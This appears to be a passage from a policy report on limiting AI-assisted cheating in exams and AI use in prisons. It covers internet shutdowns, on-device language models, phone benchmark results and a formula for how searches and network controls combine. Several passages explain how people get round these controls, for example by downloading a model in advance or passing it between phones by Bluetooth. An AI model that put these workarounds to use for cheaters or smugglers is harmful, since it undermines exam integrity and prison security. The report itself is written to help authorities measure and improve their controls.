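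The companies could estimate how much cheating they might be preventing by counting the exam-like photos they refuse during each exam session. Some of these photos would come from university students and curious users, so the companies would need to compare the count with the same hours on the days before and after. A sharp rise would suggest that some people were trying to cheat. The count would still leave out people who used another service, and official malpractice figures would miss most of them too.

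Candidates need a device in the hall to get help from AI, so the suspension only needs to stop those whom searches miss. It costs exam authorities almost nothing and lasts only a few hours a day, so it is a reasonable extra control for a national exam. It would suit ordinary lessons badly, because somebody is in class during most working hours and the service would have to stay off for all of them.

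### Shutting down the internet

Algeria, Iraq and Syria have gone much further and cut off the internet during exam periods. Algeria acted after papers for its 2016 school-leaving exam leaked on social media and the government made hundreds of thousands of candidates resit papers. In 2018 it shut down mobile and fixed connections for an hour after the start of each paper. Iraq has imposed exam shutdowns since 2015, usually for several hours in the early morning. Syria has used similar ones since 2016. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic around the world, has repeatedly recorded traffic from Iraq and Syria falling to almost nothing on exam mornings.

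A government can cut off the internet without identifying anyone, by ordering carriers to disconnect their customers. A VPN doesn't help, because it needs an internet connection. A satellite terminal may still work, as may a phone close enough to the border to reach a foreign tower. Few exam candidates will have access to either, so a shutdown probably blocks online chatbots more completely than any other control discussed here.

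It also cuts off everybody else, including shops that take card payments and clinics that keep their records online. Economists usually estimate the loss from the size of the economy and the share of it that depends on the internet:

loss = yearly output × online share × hours lost ÷ 8,760 hours in a year.

Shutting down the internet for three hours on each of 15 exam days would cost a $250 billion economy, roughly the size of Iraq's, about $64 million, assuming 5 percent of the economy is online. The true figure could be lower, because some customers will buy the same things later in the day and few shops are open at dawn. But the formula leaves out harm that can't be measured in money, such as an emergency message that doesn't arrive.

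It is much less clear whether shutdowns stop leaks. Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns against exam shutdowns, argues that there is no evidence that they prevent cheating. A shutdown can't stop an official from selling a paper the day before, or a buyer from passing it on by hand. A fall in leaks would not prove that shutdowns worked, since governments often tighten the security of the papers at the same time. It would be more informative to compare when leaked questions first appeared online in years with and without a shutdown. If most appeared the night before the exam, a shutdown on the morning of the exam could prevent little.

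The timing of a shutdown matters even more for AI. Iraq cuts off the internet in the early morning to keep a paper from spreading before candidates sit down. If the connection returns when the exam starts, a candidate with a hidden phone could use a chatbot throughout. Algeria's first-hour shutdown would only make that candidate wait. To block online AI, a shutdown would have to last for the whole exam, with the disruption that causes.

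Exam authorities can reduce leaks at far lower cost by letting fewer people see the questions beforehand. They could send each exam centre an encrypted paper and release the key shortly before the start, and the centre would then print the copies. Centres would need reliable printers and an internet connection that morning, so the government would have to keep at least part of the internet running.

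## AI models that run on the device without a connection

Even a complete internet shutdown does not stop a candidate from using an AI model already downloaded to a phone. In a prison, cutting off the network ends calls even on phones that officers never find, but those phones can still run a downloaded model. Only physical controls on the device, such as searches and lockable pouches, still apply.

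The user needs a connection only once, to download the model, and a location-based ban leaves plenty of chances to do that. A student can download it at home the night before, and a smuggler can do so before the phone goes over the prison fence. A prisoner who already has a phone needs a signal for only about 13 minutes to download a 2-gigabyte file at 20 megabits per second, and could then copy the file to other phones over Bluetooth.

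### How a model fits on a phone

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that its developers adjust during training. The space they take up depends on how precisely the device stores each one:

size in gigabytes (GB) = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers often publish models with 16 bits per parameter. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. Willison (2026) ran a quantized version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Quantization had cut the model from 55.6 GB to 16.8 GB, or about 5 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up less than 2 GB. Rounding makes a model somewhat less accurate, typically lowering its score by one to three points on a general index where the best laptop models scored in the forties, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*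 (2026).

Developers also train small models to imitate the answers of large ones, a method called distillation. Apple's latest models are distilled from Google's Gemini, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. The larger of Apple's two on-device models has 20 billion parameters, too many for a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps the full model in storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit each request.

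Memory also limits speed. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter in use. Therefore

tokens per second ≤ gigabytes the chip can read per second ÷ gigabytes it must read per token.

A chip running a compressed 70-billion-parameter model has to read about 40 GB from memory for each token it generates. An Apple laptop that reads 546 GB per second can therefore generate at most about 14 tokens per second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports an actual speed of 8 to 12. Models that use only a few of their parameters at a time run much faster on the same machine.

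The best measurements on phones come from *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which worked with the model developer Liquid AI. On an iPhone 17 Pro, LFM2.5-2.6B took 8 seconds to read a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and write 256 tokens, and used 2.3 GB of memory. Nanbeige4.2-3B took 21 seconds and 4 GB. Two models with 9 billion parameters took more than 25 seconds and 6.9 GB, which leaves little room for anything else on a 12 GB phone. Eight of the 41 models and versions tested did not run properly on the phone.

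Sha's *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone* compared flagship phones running Google's Gemma 4 and found that the iPhone chip beat every Android one. Many people have slower phones than these, but the two phone versions of Gemma 4 need only 6 and 8 GB of memory, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*. Both versions also accept images and audio, so a candidate can photograph a question instead of typing it.

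Heat and battery life are harder to assess. Phones slow down when they get hot, so a phone hidden under clothing would probably be slower than in Liquid AI's tests, which were run in a climate-controlled facility. Google says that Gemma 4 uses up to 60 percent less battery than its predecessor (Android Developers), but it would be more useful for an exam board to know how many questions a phone can answer on one charge.

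### What phones and laptops can already answer

Phones can now solve most school-level maths problems without a connection. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored 96 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from high-school maths competitions, so no model could beat it by more than four points on this test. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that its 4-billion-parameter model scored 85 percent on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test with questions from middle-school to professional level.

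GPQA Diamond is much harder than a school exam. It consists of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25 percent. The table's phone results come from Artificial Analysis, and its scores for laptop-size models are Alibaba's figures, as reported by The Decoder. Epoch AI, a research group, collected the scores for older leading models. Because the testing conditions differed, gaps of a few points mean little.

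| Model | Hardware | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Company servers | 49% |
| o1 (December 2024) | Company servers | 75% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Company servers | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Well-equipped laptop | 84% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | Well-equipped laptop | 86% |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (tested August 2026) | iPhone 17 Pro | 67% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (tested August 2026) | Phone with about 7 GB of free memory | 79% |

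The two laptop-size models also scored 89 and 93 percent on the 2026 AIME, a maths contest for strong American high-school students. A cheap school laptop would not have enough memory to run either.

The August results probably understate what the newest phone-size models can do. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* scored K2 Horizon 3.7B at 242 on a general index and LFM2.5-2.6B, which had shared first place in the August phone tests, at 171. In Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, which covers somewhat larger models, K2 Horizon 7B scored 256, slightly more than Gemma 4 31B, a model with over four times as many parameters. The leading laptop-size models scored 300.

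Small models are much worse at recalling facts because they have fewer parameters to store them in. The best phone model correctly answered only 15 percent of 6,000 specialist questions on subjects such as law, health and history. When Nanbeige did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time instead of declining, while LFM2.5-2.6B gave a wrong answer only about a fifth of the time. A candidate who relied on Nanbeige for dates and names could therefore lose marks. Candidates could reduce this risk by saving their notes on the phone and pasting the relevant page into the prompt, if they knew which page they needed.

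Time also limits how much a phone can help. Nanbeige reasons at length before it answers, and at 14 tokens per second it can write only about 850 tokens in a minute. When Artificial Analysis estimated scores with a one-minute limit on each answer, Nanbeige's average over five kinds of test fell from 63 to 18. The best model under that limit, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, scored 47. A candidate with two hours for a few long maths problems could wait for Nanbeige to finish, but one with a minute per multiple-choice question would need a faster but weaker model.

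### How long leading abilities take to reach consumer hardware

New abilities seem to reach a good laptop about a year after they appear on the leading companies' servers, and a good phone after about a year and a half to two years. Part of the delay occurs before anyone shrinks a model to fit these devices. The best downloadable models, most of them far too big for a laptop, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

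Epoch AI also found, in data up to August 2025, that models running on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

Epoch AI's general capabilities index shows a similar delay for laptops, of about 11 months. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which would fit on a well-equipped laptop after quantization, came out in February 2026 and scored about 145. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the same score at the end of March 2025. The Qwen score could be wrong by several points, and the leading models gain about 14 points a year, so the delay could be several months shorter or longer.

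The highest score on that index had reached 174 by late 2026 (Globaia), 29 points above the Qwen model. That gap equals roughly two years of progress, though newer models that run on laptops have probably closed part of it.

GPQA scores give a rough estimate of how far phone models lag behind leading ones. Nanbeige scored 67 percent in August 2026, 20 months after o1 became the first leading model to pass that score. Qwen3.5 9B scored 79 percent, 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that score, although many phones don't have enough memory to run the Qwen model. The delays may be shorter, because both phone models could have come out some time before the test. The investor Tunguz compared models on a coding test and estimated that GPT-4o's ability took 23 months to reach a phone.

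These delays matter less for school exams than for long essays. Exams don't get harder each year to keep pace with AI, so once a phone can answer nearly every question on a maths paper, better models on distant servers add little to a cheat's mark. On a long essay, a better model may still produce noticeably better work. Pupils also take years to replace their phones, so a class will not all have the newest model as soon as one phone can run it.

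### What still needs a connection

Without a connection, an on-device model cannot look up news, check facts on the web or send messages. Cutting off the connection therefore still stops a candidate from sending the questions to a friend, or a prisoner from arranging a drug delivery. It also cuts off the strongest models. Apple uses servers for complex reasoning and tasks that require several tools.

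How much an offline model helps depends heavily on the user's purpose. Most of what prisoners do with contraband phones involves other people, and an on-device model can't replace a call home or to a customer. It could help with a letter or a legal question, though its weak factual recall makes it a risky source of legal advice. It might give a maths exam candidate nearly everything a connected chatbot would.

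### Combining the controls in one formula

Most places use more than one control, so the amount of AI use that remains depends on how well they work together. A simplified formula is

U = A × (1 − D) × [(1 − N) + N × L].

- A is the share of people who try to bring in a device to use AI.
- D is the chance that staff find the device or lock it away. (In the earlier formula for the circumvention rate, D stood for uses that people gave up on.)
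- N is the chance that a network control cuts off a device that gets in.
- L is the share of the wanted help that an on-device model can give.
- U is the AI use that remains, as a share of everyone in the place. Someone who gets 60 percent of the help they wanted counts as 0.6 of a user.

The part in square brackets covers two cases. A device that keeps its connection provides all the help the user wants, and one that loses it provides only the share L of that help.

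Suppose that 20 percent of people try to bring in a device, staff stop half of the devices, and the network control cuts off 90 percent of the rest. These values are invented, and so is the 0.6 for L in the last column:

| | Every model needs a connection (L = 0) | On-device model gives 60% of the help (L = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| No network control | 10% | 10% |
| Network control (N = 0.90) | 1% | 6.4% |
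| Share of use that network control removes | 90% | 36% |
| Network control, and staff stop 75% of devices | 0.5% | 3.2% |

If L is zero, U is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10, or 1 percent. If L is 0.6, the expression in brackets is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.64, so U is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.64, or 6.4 percent. If 40 percent of the people had wanted to use AI, a U of 6.4 percent would mean a circumvention rate of 16 percent.

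A network control removes a share N × (1 − L) of the use that would otherwise remain. When L is 0.6, even a perfect control (N = 1) would remove only 40 percent. Raising N from 0.90 to 1 would cut U from 6.4 to 6 percent. Stopping half of the devices that staff now miss would cut it from 6.4 to 3.2 percent. An exam board that expects L to rise should therefore spend any extra money on searches rather than jammers.

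### Which values anyone has measured

The evidence that bans deter people from trying to use their devices is strongest in schools with lockable pouches. But the fall in phone use that teachers there reported includes both students who stopped trying and phones that the pouches kept shut, so it doesn't measure deterrence alone.

Seizures in prisons and exam halls count only the devices that staff found. Random checks would estimate how many got past staff, and adding the two would give the total brought in. If staff found devices on 0.2 percent of exam candidates and random checks suggested that another 0.3 percent still had one, then 0.5 percent of candidates brought a device and staff caught 40 percent of them. No exam board or prison system has published both figures for the same people.

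Prisons cannot get N from the log at Parchman or the jamming tests at Broad River, but they could estimate it by sending chatbot requests from test phones and counting how many get an answer.

Nobody seems to have measured L. Test scores like those above show which questions a model can answer, but not how much of the help that people want it can give. An exam board could find out by having volunteers sit a recent paper without AI, with an on-device model, or with a leading online model:

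L = (average mark with on-device AI − average mark without AI) ÷ (average mark with online AI − average mark without AI).

If volunteers averaged 68 with an on-device model, 50 with no model and 80 with an online one, L, the share of the online model's benefit that the on-device model provides, would be (68 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 0.6. The volunteers would need to use ordinary phones under the normal time limit, because a model's score on an untimed test could exaggerate how much it would help a candidate. The exam paper would also have to be newer than the models, which might have been trained on old papers and their mark schemes. Results would differ between subjects, so a single value of L for all exams would be misleading.

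Schools could estimate L for classwork by giving an on-device model a sample of the requests students type into chatbots on school laptops, and asking teachers to grade the answers. Prisons have no record of what prisoners ask AI, and a monitored chatbot on official tablets would record only the questions prisoners don't mind officers reading.

### When the same person beats several controls

The formula multiplies the chances together, which is correct only if a device that gets past the search is no more likely than any other to get past the network control. That is doubtful, because someone who spends weeks hiding a phone well will probably also find out which carrier the prison's system misses.

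Suppose that four-fifths of the people who try are casual users and one-fifth are determined. Staff stop 60 percent of the casual users' devices but only 10 percent of the determined users' devices. The network control cuts off all the casual users' devices that get in, but only half of the determined users'. Across everyone who tries, staff would still stop half of the devices and the network control would be able to cut off 90 percent.

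If every model needs a connection, determined users would now account for all the remaining use:

U = 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 1.8 percent.

That is nearly twice the original estimate of 1 percent. With L at 0.6 for both groups, U would be 6.7 percent instead of 6.4. The assumption of independence therefore causes a larger relative error when AI needs a connection, because it matters less who can get past the network control when a downloaded model gives most of the help.

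Determined users may also have a higher L, because they download a good model, test it on past papers and save their notes beforehand. A casual user whose connection fails may not have downloaded any model. This preparation would matter less if phones came with capable models built in.

Controls can also affect one another. Officers can't use a managed access system's records to find a phone that stays offline, so on-device AI could both weaken the network control and lower D in a prison. If D fell from 0.50 to 0.40, U would rise from 6.4 to 7.7 percent. Network controls may also lower A, since few people would pay thousands of dollars to smuggle in a phone that could run a chatbot but not make calls.

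An exam board or prison could test all its controls at once instead of estimating each of these effects separately. It could pay people to try to get help from AI without staff catching them, telling some to improvise and giving others weeks and a budget to prepare. The share who got useful answers would show how well the controls worked together, though an exam board would still need random checks to learn how many real candidates try.
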